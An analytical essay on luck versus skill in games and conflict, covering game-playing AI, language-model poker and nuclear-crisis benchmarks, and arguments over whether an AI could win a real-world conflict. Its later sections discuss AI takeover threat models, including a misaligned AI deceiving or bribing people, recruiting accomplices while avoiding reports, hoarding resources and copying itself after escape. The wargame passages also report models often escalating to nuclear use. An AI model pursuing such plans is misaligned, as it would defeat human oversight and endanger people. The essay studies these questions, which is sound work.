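The search adds about 120 Elo points to the move network's strength, but only if the program stays close to the network's original move probabilities. When the researchers let it move as far from them as the search suggested, it became about 360 points weaker than the move network alone, because it had adapted too closely to an imaginary opponent that played exactly like itself.

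Training took a week on 16 graphics processors, plus four days on four of them for the belief network. Sokota and colleagues estimate that this would cost less than $8,000, compared with at least $3 million for DeepNash.

### Ataraxos against the champions

In July 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, who had won four world championships and had been ranked first for more than 600 weeks. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could repeat anything that worked. He received $100 for each win and $50 for each draw, plus a $1,000 fee.

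Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four. If the players were equal, a given side would do this well in fewer than three of 10,000 such matches. That calculation assumes the games were independent, but they were not, because Niemeijer kept changing his approach. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion who had worked on DeepNash, thought Ataraxos had a large handicap because only its opponent could adapt.

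The following month, people attending the Stratego world championship played 40 games against Ataraxos and won two of them.

Ataraxos had more trouble with Barrage Stratego, a fast version in which each side has only eight pieces. It played four series of 50 games, the first three without search because the belief network wasn't ready:

| Opponent | World rank | Search | Won | Lost | Drawn | Score |
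|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg | 4 | No | 29 | 17 | 4 | 62% |
| Sébastien Crot | 3 | No | 36 | 12 | 2 | 74% |
| Pim Niemeijer | 1 | No | 26 | 21 | 3 | 55% |
| Pim Niemeijer | 1 | Yes | 31 | 14 | 5 | 67% |

The result of the third series could easily have been luck, since a player facing an equally strong opponent will do at least this well more than a quarter of the time. The last series is much better evidence that Ataraxos is the stronger player, especially since Niemeijer had already had 50 games to study a very similar opponent. He still won more than a quarter of the games in that last series.

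### How randomization narrows margins

Good Stratego players randomize a lot. According to Sokota and colleagues, this lets competent players beat top players more often than in chess, and can make the margin between two players smaller than their results against others would suggest.

Suppose Anna scores 91 percent against Ben, and Ben scores 91 percent against Carl. Each gap is 400 Elo points, so the formula predicts Anna will score 99 percent against Carl. But suppose one game in ten depends entirely on a guess that either player is equally likely to get right. Anna then loses 5 percent of her games to anybody, even if she plays perfectly, so she can't score more than 95 percent against Carl.

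In 10,000 games that Obscuro played against itself, ten ended on such guesses within six moves per side. All ten ended because one player had failed to guard against a queen attacking the king along a diagonal, either the one described above or the matching one that leads to White's king. Zhang and Sandholm think most or all of these short games were part of optimal play, since a player who guards against every possible attack falls behind when no attack comes.

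Obscuro takes this risk against everyone because it doesn't estimate its opponent's strength. Its first move as Black opens the diagonal to its own king in about 0.9 percent of games. A beginner who has memorized the trap can therefore beat Obscuro in two moves, though in fewer than one game in a hundred.

An equilibrium player sometimes gambles when it would do better against a weak opponent by waiting. In one endgame, White is slightly behind but can give up a rook to draw the enemy king forward, then attack the king with a bishop from either of two directions. If White picks the direction at random, the attack wins immediately half the time and otherwise leaves White far behind. This gamble is probably White's best option against a perfect opponent, though White would probably beat a much weaker one more often by playing on without it.

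Obscuro's results are consistent with narrower margins, but there are too few to measure the effect. If chess.com's ratings worked exactly like Elo ratings, beating the top player 16–4 would put Obscuro at about 2560. The Elo formula would then predict a score between 96 and 99.8 percent against players rated from 1450 to 2006, and Obscuro scored 97 percent against them. Even a perfect player would occasionally lose to an opponent that chose legal moves at random. Obscuro won all 1,000 of its games against such an opponent, so its chance of losing one is probably below 0.3 percent.

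### One game compared with many hands

The table compares how often the better player succeeds against top human players in different kinds of contest. The figure for chess comes from the Elo formula, and the last two come from estimates of edge and standard deviation. The others are actual scores, with draws counted as half.

| Contest | Better player | Opponent | Score or chance of being ahead |
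|---|---|---|---|
| One game of chess | Engine rated 3,600 | Champion rated 2,850 | 99% |
| One game of Stratego | Ataraxos | Pim Niemeijer | 85% |
| One game of Fog of War chess | Obscuro | Top-ranked player | 80% |
| One game of Generals.io | Straka's agent | The two strongest humans | 74% and 64% |
| One game of Barrage Stratego | Ataraxos | Pim Niemeijer | 67% |
| Ten games of backgammon | A perfect player | The best humans | 56% |
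| 100 hands of poker | Libratus | Four specialists | 52% |

In the online strategy game Generals.io, both players move at the same time and see only the area around their own territory. The only random element is the map, which the game generates at the start.

In full-length Stratego and Fog of War chess, the better player's win rate or score in single games was about 80 to 95 percent, depending on the opponent. Hidden information can also make single games much less predictable, as in the shorter Barrage games and Generals.io. Even so, one game is much stronger evidence of who is better than one hand of poker is. With ordinary dealing, Libratus would need about 20,000 hands to have an 80 percent chance of being ahead.

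One reason is that a single game contains many decisions. Obscuro's games against itself last about 117 moves on average, counting both sides, and the 20 games between Ataraxos and Niemeijer lasted about 600. A player who chooses slightly better each time can build up an advantage and often recover from a bad guess. Recovery is harder in Barrage, where each side has only eight pieces, which may be why Niemeijer did better at it. But the difference between Ataraxos's 85 percent against him in the full game and 67 percent in Barrage is only about two standard errors, and he had more practice against the program by the time they played Barrage.

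The number of decisions can't be the whole explanation, because 100 hands of poker also involve hundreds of decisions and the result is still close to a coin toss.

A program's winning rate also depends on how much stronger it is than its opponents, as well as on the game. DeepNash's score fell from 84 to 68 percent when it met stronger players. In Generals.io, Straka and colleagues report that their agent won 88 percent of its games against people in the lowest rating band and 70 percent against those in the highest. This makes it hard to say how much of the contrast with backgammon is due to dice, because the best backgammon players lose very little to a perfect opponent, while the best Stratego players may still be making large mistakes that nobody has identified.

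The absence of dice and cards probably matters most in the comparison with poker, where a shuffled deck adds luck to every hand whether or not the players want it. In Fog of War chess and Stratego, players have some control over how much they leave to chance. For example, they can use moves to find out where the enemy's pieces are. Both sides do this in Fog of War chess, so the number of possible positions almost never gets as large as it could.

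Players can also choose when to take risks. In one game against the top-ranked human, Obscuro was losing and sent its queen a long way to attack the enemy king, leaving its own king undefended. The opponent could easily have stopped the attack or struck back, but did not see it coming, and Obscuro won. Most games of Fog of War chess, including most of those in this match, end after one side loses pieces to something it couldn't see. Zhang and Sandholm regard such losses as a normal result of calculated risks, and think stronger players are better at limiting their own risks and forcing opponents to take bigger ones.

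People who played against Ataraxos felt that the program was extraordinarily lucky, because its gambles kept paying off and it always seemed to have the right pieces in the right places. Stratego has no dice, so much of that apparent luck must have been skill.

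## How strong is AI where it cannot practise against an exact copy of the contest?

General-purpose AI models are still much weaker at poker than programs that practised it for hundreds of millions of hands. But by May 2026 the best one tested was losing to a superhuman program about as fast as four top human specialists had lost to Libratus. Such models have also played the role of national leaders in simulated nuclear crises, where nobody knows what perfect play is.

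### What an exact copy supplies

The superhuman programs described so far all trained on an exact copy of the contest they would later face. That copy included the odds and payoffs, such as the 1-in-36 chance of rolling a double six in backgammon or the number of chips each poker pot is worth, so the programs did not have to learn them from experience.

An exact copy also gives a program feedback on rare situations. A professional who plays 1,500 hands of poker a day will meet a one-in-a-million situation about once every two years, while a program that plays 100 million practice hands will meet it about 100 times. After a practice game, the program can also look up what its opponent was hiding. The Stratego program Ataraxos learned to guess the types of enemy pieces this way, using a simulator that updated millions of board positions per second.

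Tesauro warned in 1995 that TD-Gammon's method might lose this advantage outside games, for example in controlling robots or trading in financial markets. In a game, the program picks the next position from a list of legal ones. A robot may first have to learn how its motors affect its surroundings, and a trading program may have only a fixed amount of past market data to learn from. Three decades later, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* lists military conflict among the real-world settings with hidden information, but says that practical AI is within reach for problems where "fast, accurate simulators can be constructed".

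A government planning a war has to estimate both the odds and the payoffs. It has few past cases to check its estimates against, and none for a nuclear war between two nuclear powers.

### Poker without rehearsal

Language models such as GPT and Claude learn mainly from text, including poker strategy books, forum discussions and the output of programs that compute equilibria. The models in the following tests had no special training in poker. Each played at least 5,000 hands against the superhuman GTO Wizard AI, and the scores are adjusted for luck. The figures come from Provost and colleagues and *PokerSkill*.

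| Player | Loss (mbb per hand) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with expert rules | 57 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with expert rules | 80 | 29 |
| Expert rules without a language model | 132 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 132 | 25 |
| GPT-5.3 | 160 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 170 | 28 |
| Slumbot, a specialised program from 2018 | 194 | 41 |
| A player who folds whenever possible | 646 | 33 |

Provost and colleagues did not test human professionals, though they mention that strong ones win about 50 mbb per hand against their usual opponents. The four specialists who faced Libratus lost 147 mbb per hand. The comparison with GPT-5.5's result is rough, because two superhuman programs may win different amounts from the same mistakes. Still, it suggests that GPT-5.5 loses about as much through its mistakes as very good human players do.

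If GPT-5.5 mixes its actions as poorly as GPT-5.3 did, it would probably do worse against a person who had time to study it. According to *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026), language models have trouble learning from records of human play how often to take each action. A record of a hand shows what the player did, but not how often he would have done something else.

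In *PokerSkill*, a conventional program identified the kind of situation the model was in and gave it relevant advice written by human experts. The advice covered about 60 betting patterns and 23 classes of hand. It reduced GPT-5.5's loss by 75 mbb per hand, or about 2.3 standard errors, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck. A simple program that followed the same rules lost 132 mbb per hand, more than the model did, so the rules alone don't explain the model's results. But the experts had studied the output of programs that compute equilibria, so their advice passed on some of the benefits of exact practice.

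Some of the models' losses came from misreading the cards. In one hand, Claude Opus 4.6 held a four and a seven, with two more fours on the table, but reasoned as if it held a king and a queen and had no pair. Software that kept track of the cards could prevent such errors.

Small models can have a more basic problem, which is that they often fail to act on their own stated beliefs. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) tested three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters on five small games, including Kuhn's three-card poker. At each decision, they asked the model for an action and, separately, for its beliefs about what the opponent was hiding. The action was a best response to those beliefs 39 to 53 percent of the time, compared with 36 to 38 percent for random choices. The experiment does not show whether leading models, which are much larger, have the same problem.

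### Playing against other models

In the largest of these poker tests, *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), ten language models played one another for 900,000 hands, or 20,000 for each pair. The researchers used duplicate dealing, and they revealed both players' cards after every hand so the models could learn about each other faster. They told the models to maximize their average winnings, since a model might otherwise play cautiously to protect its money or try to be entertaining.

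GPT-5.2 came first, winning an average of 466 mbb per hand. This is more than three times Libratus's margin over the professionals, yet GPT-5.2 won only 57 to 76 percent of its matches, depending on the opponent.

The field contained no human and no specialised program, so success against it is weak evidence of strength. GPT-5 mini lost 949 mbb per hand, more than it would have lost by folding every time, and accounted for about two thirds of all losses. Grok 4 came third, with a gain of 271. Against GTO Wizard AI it had lost 600, with a standard error of 151, which is about as bad as always folding. The two tests used different prompts and amounts of money, but such a reversal is not surprising. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a program can do well against fixed opponents by exploiting their flaws while remaining easy to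 exploit itself.

Skill at chess did not carry over to poker either. Gemini 3 Pro was the best of these models at chess but lost 152 mbb per hand at poker.

Smaller tests can be very misleading. In *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026), seven models each played 100 hands against Slumbot. GPT-5 mini did best, gaining 2.4 big blinds per hand, while the larger GPT-5 lost 0.7. With ordinary dealing, the standard error over 100 hands is about 2.5 big blinds, so these scores are almost no evidence of which model is better. Over 180,000 hands in *Game Arena*, GPT-5 mini finished last by a wide margin.

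*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) also used only 100 games per pairing, but its main result is more convincing because it was the same for every model. A fast version of counterfactual regret minimization beat all of them at two simpler forms of poker, though some of the larger models beat programs that had not learned an equilibrium strategy. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and o4-mini, are now old. Most of the models in the 2025 tournaments are old too. One of those tournaments was Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, in which 17 models played 20,000 hands at tables of ten.

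### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next action, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told it was an accident.

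At least one side threatened to use nuclear weapons in every game. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, or went further, in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and accidents turned two of GPT-5.2's less extreme attacks into it. No model ever made a concession, even when losing.

The results depended heavily on whether the scenario had a deadline. Against the other two models, Claude won all six games without a deadline but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. GPT-5.2 usually showed restraint when there was no deadline, and its opponents learned to predict this, but it escalated sharply when time was about to run out.

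A dozen games per model is not many. If deadlines made no difference, chance would still produce a split as uneven as GPT-5.2's about 6 percent of the time. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Payne notes this problem but thinks the time limits were the main cause, because each model behaved similarly across scenarios.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used far more runs and much simpler tasks. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, varied the country and the wording, and put each resulting question five times to each of eight models, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of their answers, and chose actual use in less than 2 percent. A model gave the same answer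 all five times to only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and for 24 percent its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

These choices also depended on the country the model was advising. The average rate of nuclear threats and use was 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. This difference may reflect real countries' nuclear policies rather than bias. A change caused by language alone is harder to justify. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Jensen and colleagues gave nine models the same history of a fictional conflict in different languages. They report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

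Many of the models would probably be unreliable advisers in a crisis, but the tests are weak evidence of how a real war would go. The poker scores measure how well a model plays the actual game, but in a wargame the designers decide what counts as winning, what each action achieves and how often accidents happen. In Payne's games, for example, two of the three all-out nuclear wars would not have happened without the rule about accidents. Running the simulation a million times would show precisely how the models behave under those rules, but not whether the rules are right. The benchmark of Jensen and colleagues has no winner, and they had no answers from human experts to compare with the models' answers.

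### Practising on an imperfect copy

Some researchers have tried to apply their game-playing methods to defense. In 2019 *Wired* reported that Tuomas Sandholm, one of the creators of Libratus, had founded the company Strategy Robot, which had a US Army contract worth up to $10 million. The contract shows the army was interested, but it is not evidence that the methods work in war.

A general-purpose model could also create its own opportunities to practise. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark* (2025), Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues had language models write poker programs, which then competed in a tournament. Tom's Hardware reports in *AI enthusiast builds GPT-6 Astra-powered bot to take on Balatro's Gold Stake* that a newer model, using Python code for its calculations, repeatedly beat the hardest difficulty of Balatro, a single-player card game.

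The rules of poker are public and exact, so a model that can write software can build a perfect copy of the game. The same is sometimes possible for part of a real conflict. An attacker trying to break into a computer system may be able to install the same software and practise on it. But a simulator of a whole war would need assumptions about how soldiers, officials and untested weapons would behave, and some of those assumptions would probably be wrong.

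More practice can't correct such errors. Suppose a simulator gives a plan a 30 percent chance of success when the true chance is 20 percent. After *n* practice runs, the typical error in the estimated chance is

error = √(*b*² + *s*²/*n*)

Here *b* is the simulator's own error, 0.10, and *s* is the standard deviation of a single run, about 0.46. The typical error is 0.11 after 100 runs and 0.10 after a million. More runs almost eliminate the second term but leave the first unchanged, because every run repeats the same mistake. An error of this size can reverse a decision, such as whether to accept a double in backgammon, where the threshold is 25 percent.

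Searching for the best plan can make the problem worse. Suppose a program compares 1,000 equally good plans, and the simulator's errors about their chances of success are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The plan that looks best will, on average, look about 32 points better than it is, so the program is likely to choose a plan that exploits a flaw in the simulator.

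An imperfect simulator can still be useful. TD-Gammon's errors largely cancelled out when it compared similar positions. In the same way, a simulator may be reliable for choosing between two similar invasion plans but unreliable for deciding whether to invade at all. A planner could also build several simulators with different assumptions and look for a plan that works in all of them. This protects against errors that the simulators don't share.

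The AI's human opponents would have no exact copy of a war to practise on either, and a model that reasons better from the same limited evidence could still have a large advantage. It would be hard to know how large, though. Rollouts measured how many points per game the best backgammon players were losing through mistakes, but they work only because a computer can play out the rest of the real game thousands of times.

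## Does real-world conflict resemble poker more than chess?

Real-world conflict is more like poker than chess, because the sides hide things from each other and luck affects the result. It differs from both games in that it usually involves more than two players, their interests partly overlap, they start with unequal resources, and they can only guess at the odds. Even a perfect strategist would probably lose sometimes, but the comparison with poker doesn't show that it would lose often, as several writers conclude. A better strategist can find out some of what its opponents are hiding and choose plans that depend less on luck.

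### Clausewitz's card games

In *On War*, published in 1832, Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general who fought against Napoleon, famously called war "of all branches of human activity the most like a gambling game". The quotation is from the older translation on Bibliomania's page *A second ground consists in the imperfect knowledge of circumstances*. He thought that mathematical calculation could never find a firm basis in war, because commanders know little about their circumstances and luck affects everything they do.

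Clausewitz used the word "friction" for the many small difficulties that separate a real war from a war on paper. For example, fog keeps a report from reaching the commander, or rain turns a three-hour march into an eight-hour one. Neither chess nor poker has this friction. A knight always arrives on the square its player chose, and a poker player who decides to raise always gets the chips into the pot.

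Murray (2023), in *Geniuses Dare to Ride Their Luck*, argues that Clausewitz did not have poker in mind when he mentioned cards, as modern readers tend to assume, because Germans did not play it until after his death. Murray identifies the games Clausewitz meant as faro, skat and ombre. In a U.S. Army War College interview about the article, also titled *Geniuses Dare to Ride Their Luck* (2023), he describes faro as almost pure luck, with players who bet on which card the banker will turn up and barely interact with one another. Skat requires skill, but luck can ruin a good hand or rescue a terrible one. Ombre rewards daring, and two of its three players often ally for a time against the third, according to a passage from Murray's article quoted in *Wargame SITREP 231009 N5 Plans* (2023), a post on a wargaming blog.

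If war were like faro, a card game of pure luck, intelligence would be useless to an honest player. But faro was notorious for cheating, and a banker who marks the cards can win reliably. Murray thinks cheating would let a genius "rise above or even write the rules". The possibility of cheating weakens the idea that luck protects the less intelligent side. An AI that could read its opponents' messages would be like a poker player who sees everybody's cards.

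The comparison with cards also exaggerates the role of luck, because card players are dealt their hands at random while governments spend years building the armies they will fight with.

### Von Neumann on bluffing

John von Neumann, the mathematician who founded game theory, reportedly said that chess is not a game but "a well-defined form of computation", because every position has a correct answer even if nobody can find it. He contrasted it with real life, which "consists of bluffing, of little tactics of deception". Today in Science History credits the remark to *The Ascent of Man* by Jacob Bronowski, who was recalling a conversation from many years earlier. Justin Conrad's book *Gambling and War* argues that poker is a better metaphor for war than chess or dice, according to Dobkin's *Gambler-in-Chief* (2017).

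Von Neumann did not mean that bluffing puts conflict beyond calculation. He was analyzing simplified poker by 1926, as *The emergence of bluff in poker-like games* (2009) recounts, and he later proved that every finite two-player zero-sum game has an optimal mixed strategy. Poker programs now come close enough to such strategies to beat the best humans. On his view, then, a strategist needs a kind of calculation that machines now do very well.

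Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern described two reasons to bluff: to look strong when weak, and to look weak when strong. The Stratego program DeepNash learned to do both, and *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* gives an example of each. In the first, DeepNash chased an enemy 8 with a low-ranking scout, as if the scout were its 10, the highest-ranking piece. The opponent tried to capture the supposed 10 with a spy and lost the spy. In the second, DeepNash moved its real 10, and the opponent suspected a bluff, attacked with an 8 and lost it. In both cases, the player who was worse at guessing lost a piece because of the hidden information.

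### Opponents who randomize

Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, has applied the theory of mixed strategies to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Armies learn to avoid being predictable, so no single strategy is sure to defeat them. Weisiger concludes that even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant share of the time. The German attack on France in 1940 succeeded, but it could have ended in disaster if the Allies had reacted faster. He writes that an AGI might have identified the best available gamble but would still have been taking a risk.

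Weisiger does not estimate how often a perfect intelligence would lose, and loss rates vary widely between games. In matching pennies, a player who chooses by coin toss wins half the time against any opponent. The best players of Fog of War chess and Stratego also randomize, but they scored only 20 and 15 percent, respectively, against superhuman programs.

Randomizing also protects a defender only against attacks the defender has thought of. Suppose an attacker can choose among ten equally good routes and the defender can guard three. If the defender picks the three at random, the attacker gets through 70 percent of the time, however intelligent the attacker is. Now suppose the attacker discovers an eleventh route. If the defender also knows about it, the attacker's chance rises only to 8/11, or 73 percent, but if the defender doesn't, the attacker can use it to get through every time.

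Weisiger thinks an AGI would be most likely to outperform humans in cyberspace, where an attack often depends on a flaw that the defender has not noticed. He doubts that this would leave an enemy defenseless, because the most important systems are not connected to the internet and he sees no reliable way to reach them. The Stuxnet worm did reach an isolated network in Iran, probably after somebody carried it in on a USB stick, and damaged uranium centrifuges there, but it did not disable the country.

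Weisiger expects a military AGI to have blind spots, especially when it is new, and motivated opponents would look for them. But the people who learned to beat programs at Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 could play them repeatedly, and defenders in a real conflict might not have that chance.

Several of Weisiger's other arguments are about resources and have little to do with luck. Getting through a well-prepared defense takes a lot of resources, even by the easiest route. Each new weapon prompts countermeasures, as drones in Ukraine have prompted jamming and nets. An army that relies on advanced machines has to keep replacing the ones it loses. Military victory also may not bring political control, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq.

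These arguments concern a country that develops AGI before its rivals do. A misaligned AI acting for itself, by contrast, might not need to govern a hostile population, and it might already be running inside its opponents' computer systems. But it would probably start without an army, and it would depend on power stations and chip factories that people operate.

### Starting with too few pieces

Hoel (2021), in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, gives the most general form of the argument about resources. He imagines an AI a hundred times smarter than a human at every kind of problem people work on, and has it play chess with only its king and pawns. A mediocre player with a full set of pieces could beat it easily. In the strategy game StarCraft, he suggests, delaying the AI's start by 30 seconds would probably be enough for great human players to beat it consistently.

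Hoel then describes a game called "Conquer the World", in which one agent must defeat every nation on Earth without dying. In StarCraft terms, the AI begins with a single worker and humanity's bases already cover the map. He thinks no strategy can win this game consistently, however intelligent the player is.

Hoel is clearly right that a large enough disadvantage in material defeats any amount of skill, but an AI may not have to fight from such a position. Unlike a chess player, it could quietly gather more resources before the conflict begins, and it could bribe, persuade or deceive people into changing sides. One of Hoel's readers also suggested that an AI might never have to fight, because people would hand over more and more decisions to it until they could not manage without it.

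Hoel later became more worried about AI. In *I am Bing, and I am evil* (2023), he calls strong concern about it reasonable and points out that an escaped AI could copy itself a million times. The copies would need computers to run on, so resources would still matter, but the AI would no longer be the lone agent of his earlier essay.

### Chaos and prediction

Hoel's other argument is about chaos. If a superintelligence can't predict next week's weather, he asks, how could it conquer the world?

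In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the round disks on the table. The number of bounces that a player can predict is therefore roughly

*n* = log(*D*/*e*) / log 5

where *D* is the size of a disk and *e* is the initial uncertainty. If the disks are 2.4 centimeters wide and a player knows the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimeter, *n* is 3.4. An AI that measured the position a million times more precisely, to within the width of an atom, would get *n* = 12. A millionfold improvement adds fewer than nine bounces.

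Weather forecasting has a similar limit. In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) write that detailed simulations predict the weather more than about ten days ahead less accurately than historical averages for the same place. They argue that parts of human behavior may be just as unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate.

This is a good objection to some stories about AI takeover. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes one in which an AI says something that slightly changes its keeper's tone of voice in the next conversation, setting off a chain of events that ends in disaster. To plan this, the AI would have to predict every link in the chain, and chaos probably makes that impossible.

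Chaos is a much weaker objection to simpler plans. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* points out that the same argument would rule out human planning, yet humans carry out plans in a chaotic world. To show that an AI couldn't do much better, one would have to show that humans have already found nearly all the regularities worth using. People can also control some systems they can't predict. A double pendulum, for example, swings chaotically, but a fast enough vibration holds it upright.

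One of Heninger and Johnson's readers made the same point about pinball. An expert keeps the ball in parts of the table where the flippers can reach it, rather than calculating where it will be after 12 bounces. Another reader replied that opponents are harder to control than pinballs, because they notice what is happening and correct for it. They can also base their decisions on random numbers that the AI can neither predict nor influence. Steering a chaotic system usually requires repeated small adjustments, so it becomes much harder when someone else is adjusting in the opposite direction.

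### Long-range plans

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman accept that AI may become far better than humans at processing information, but argue that this ability is less valuable for long-term strategy than for tasks such as engineering. Over a long period, so many people make unpredictable decisions that an elaborate plan may do no better than a simple rule. An AI might completely outclass a human engineer but would have a much smaller advantage over a human chief executive.

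Barak and Edelman also argue that people facing a hostile AI would have help from AI systems built for short-term tasks, such as finding security flaws or writing provably secure software. They therefore think the right comparison is between an AI with long-term goals and humans with powerful AI tools.

When the Allies planned the Normandy landings of 1944, they could calculate the tides and the phases of the moon months in advance, but they could forecast the weather only a few days ahead. More intelligent planners could not have predicted June's weather in January either. The Allies worked around this limit by choosing a few days in June when the tide and moonlight would be suitable, then waiting for the forecast before making the final decision. When the forecast was bad, they postponed the invasion by a day.

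Barak and Edelman support their argument with the test scores of Swedish men entering the army. Men who became doctors had scored 1.2 standard deviations above average, while those who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored only 0.85 above. If fast information processing were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect the leaders of companies and countries to come from the top 0.1 percent, about three standard deviations above average.

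This is weak evidence about AI. Medical schools select students largely by academic performance, while boards and voters also care about experience, connections and charm. The scores reflect whom people chose as leaders, not how much a leader would gain from being far more intelligent than any human. Scores also rose with company size, from 0.4 standard deviations for the heads of the smallest firms in the table to 0.85 for the heads of the largest, which suggests that intelligence does help with bigger jobs.

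Barak and Edelman's argument about training is also dated. They argued that if an AI learns only from the final result, and each step has some chance of leading to a dead end, long tasks give it very little to learn from. With a 1 percent chance of a dead end at each step, only 0.7 percent of attempts get through 500 steps. When they wrote, this kind of trial-and-error learning had rarely succeeded outside games and other simple settings. Developers have since used it to train models that write software and prove theorems over many steps.

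Their point about human defenders with AI tools is stronger, but it assumes that people can trust those tools and that the tools are nearly as capable as the hostile AI. If the best defensive systems were copies of that AI, or shared its aims, they would not help.

### Finding one plan that works

A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that an AI needs to find only one plan that works, and doesn't have to be better at long-term planning in general.

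A large range of options does favor whoever can search it best. Suppose one plan in a million would succeed, and planners always recognize such a plan when they consider it. A group of people who consider 10,000 plans has about a 1 percent chance of finding one. An AI that considers ten million has a 99.995 percent chance. The AI has this advantage only if workable plans exist but are rare. If no plan can work, as Hoel believes, considering a thousand times as many plans makes no difference.

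The calculation also assumes that the AI can recognize a good plan without trying it. A chess engine can do this fairly well because it has the exact rules of the game. An AI planning a takeover would have only an imperfect model of the world, and if it searched through many plans, it could choose one that looks good only because the model is wrong.

Testing a plan in the real world would reduce this problem but might reveal the AI's intentions. Suppose an AI needs one human accomplice, and one person in a thousand would agree to help. If it approached 5,000 people, it would have a 99 percent chance of finding one. But if even one in a hundred of the others reported the approach, the authorities would receive about 50 reports. An AI good at judging people could approach fewer of them, so better information of this kind would also make it safer to act.

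### Scouting and safer plans

Skill at gathering information can reduce uncertainty and the role of luck in a conflict, but not eliminate them. Suppose an army must cross one of two bridges, and the enemy has mined one. A general who chooses blindly has a 50 percent chance of picking the safe bridge. A spy who correctly identifies the mined bridge 90 percent of the time raises that chance to 90 percent.

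Spying doesn't help if the defender hasn't decided yet. If the enemy can move a single unit between the bridges and tosses a coin just before the attack to choose which one to guard, a spy can't learn the choice beforehand. The general would have to see the unit's final position in time to change course. How much a superior intelligence gains by scouting therefore depends on whether it needs to know facts that already exist, such as where a data center gets its electricity, or choices people haven't made yet.

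A skillful player can also choose plans that work for more of the possible outcomes. In backgammon, a lone piece one step in front of an enemy piece is vulnerable to 11 of the 36 possible rolls. At six steps, up to 17 rolls hit it. A good player often finds a play that exposes nothing, and considers these odds when he has to leave a piece exposed, so fewer rolls can hurt him even though the dice are just as random.

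Backgammon players can't avoid risk forever, because the rules require them to play every roll if they legally can. In a real conflict, an attacker can often wait until conditions are better. The Allies did so before the Normandy landings in 1944, though their plans might have leaked if they had waited long.

### Conflict and the four games

The table compares conflict with chess, backgammon, two-player poker and Stratego. In the last column, the underdog is the side that would probably lose if luck evened out, given its skill and resources.

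| Feature | Chess | Backgammon | Two-player poker | Stratego | Real-world conflict | Whom it helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | None | None | Private cards | Ranks of enemy pieces | Plans, forces and abilities | The underdog if it can randomize; the better strategist if it can scout or deceive |
| Chance | None | Dice | Shuffled cards | None | Weather, accidents, breakdowns | The underdog |
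| Number of players | Two | Two | Two | Two | Usually many | Whoever gains allies |
| Interests wholly opposed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Whoever bargains or threatens better |
| Starting balance | Almost equal | Equal | Equal over many hands | Equal | Often very unequal | The side with more resources |
| Repetition | Easy | Easy | Thousands of hands | Easy | Rare, and sometimes impossible | The underdog |
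| Known odds | Exact rules, no dice | Exact | Exact for the cards | Exact rules, no dice | Rough estimates | The better forecaster, if the evidence is good enough |

People who expect luck to protect humanity from a more intelligent AI usually treat humanity as the underdog, which makes sense if the AI has overwhelming ability and enough resources to use it. But if Hoel is right about the starting balance, the AI is the underdog, and only luck gives it any hope of winning. A lone worker in StarCraft, for example, would benefit from an earthquake that destroyed its opponent's bases. Arguments from luck and arguments from resources therefore don't simply add up, because the bigger humanity's material advantage is, the less humanity should want the result to depend on luck.

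The lack of repetition also helps the underdog and keeps both sides from learning. Poker professionals had 20 days to test Libratus, but neither humanity nor an AI could practice a decisive conflict against the real opponent without starting it.

The last row involves a deeper kind of ignorance than not knowing an opponent's cards. *A Survey of Decision Making in Adversarial Games* (2022) distinguishes imperfect information from incomplete information, where a player doesn't know what game is being played and may not know who else is playing, what they can do or what they want. A poker player knows that nobody will join partway through a hand or add a new kind of card. Murray doubts that game theory is useful for war if it requires rational players and a fixed deck.

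An unfamiliar game can favor the better strategist, which may understand it sooner than its opponents. It can also make a careful strategist less willing to fight, because a plan that would work very well in the game it imagines may fail badly in the real one.

### More players and shared interests

Unlike chess and two-player poker, conflict also involves more than two players, and their interests partly overlap. With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose on average, and the others may all target the strongest player.

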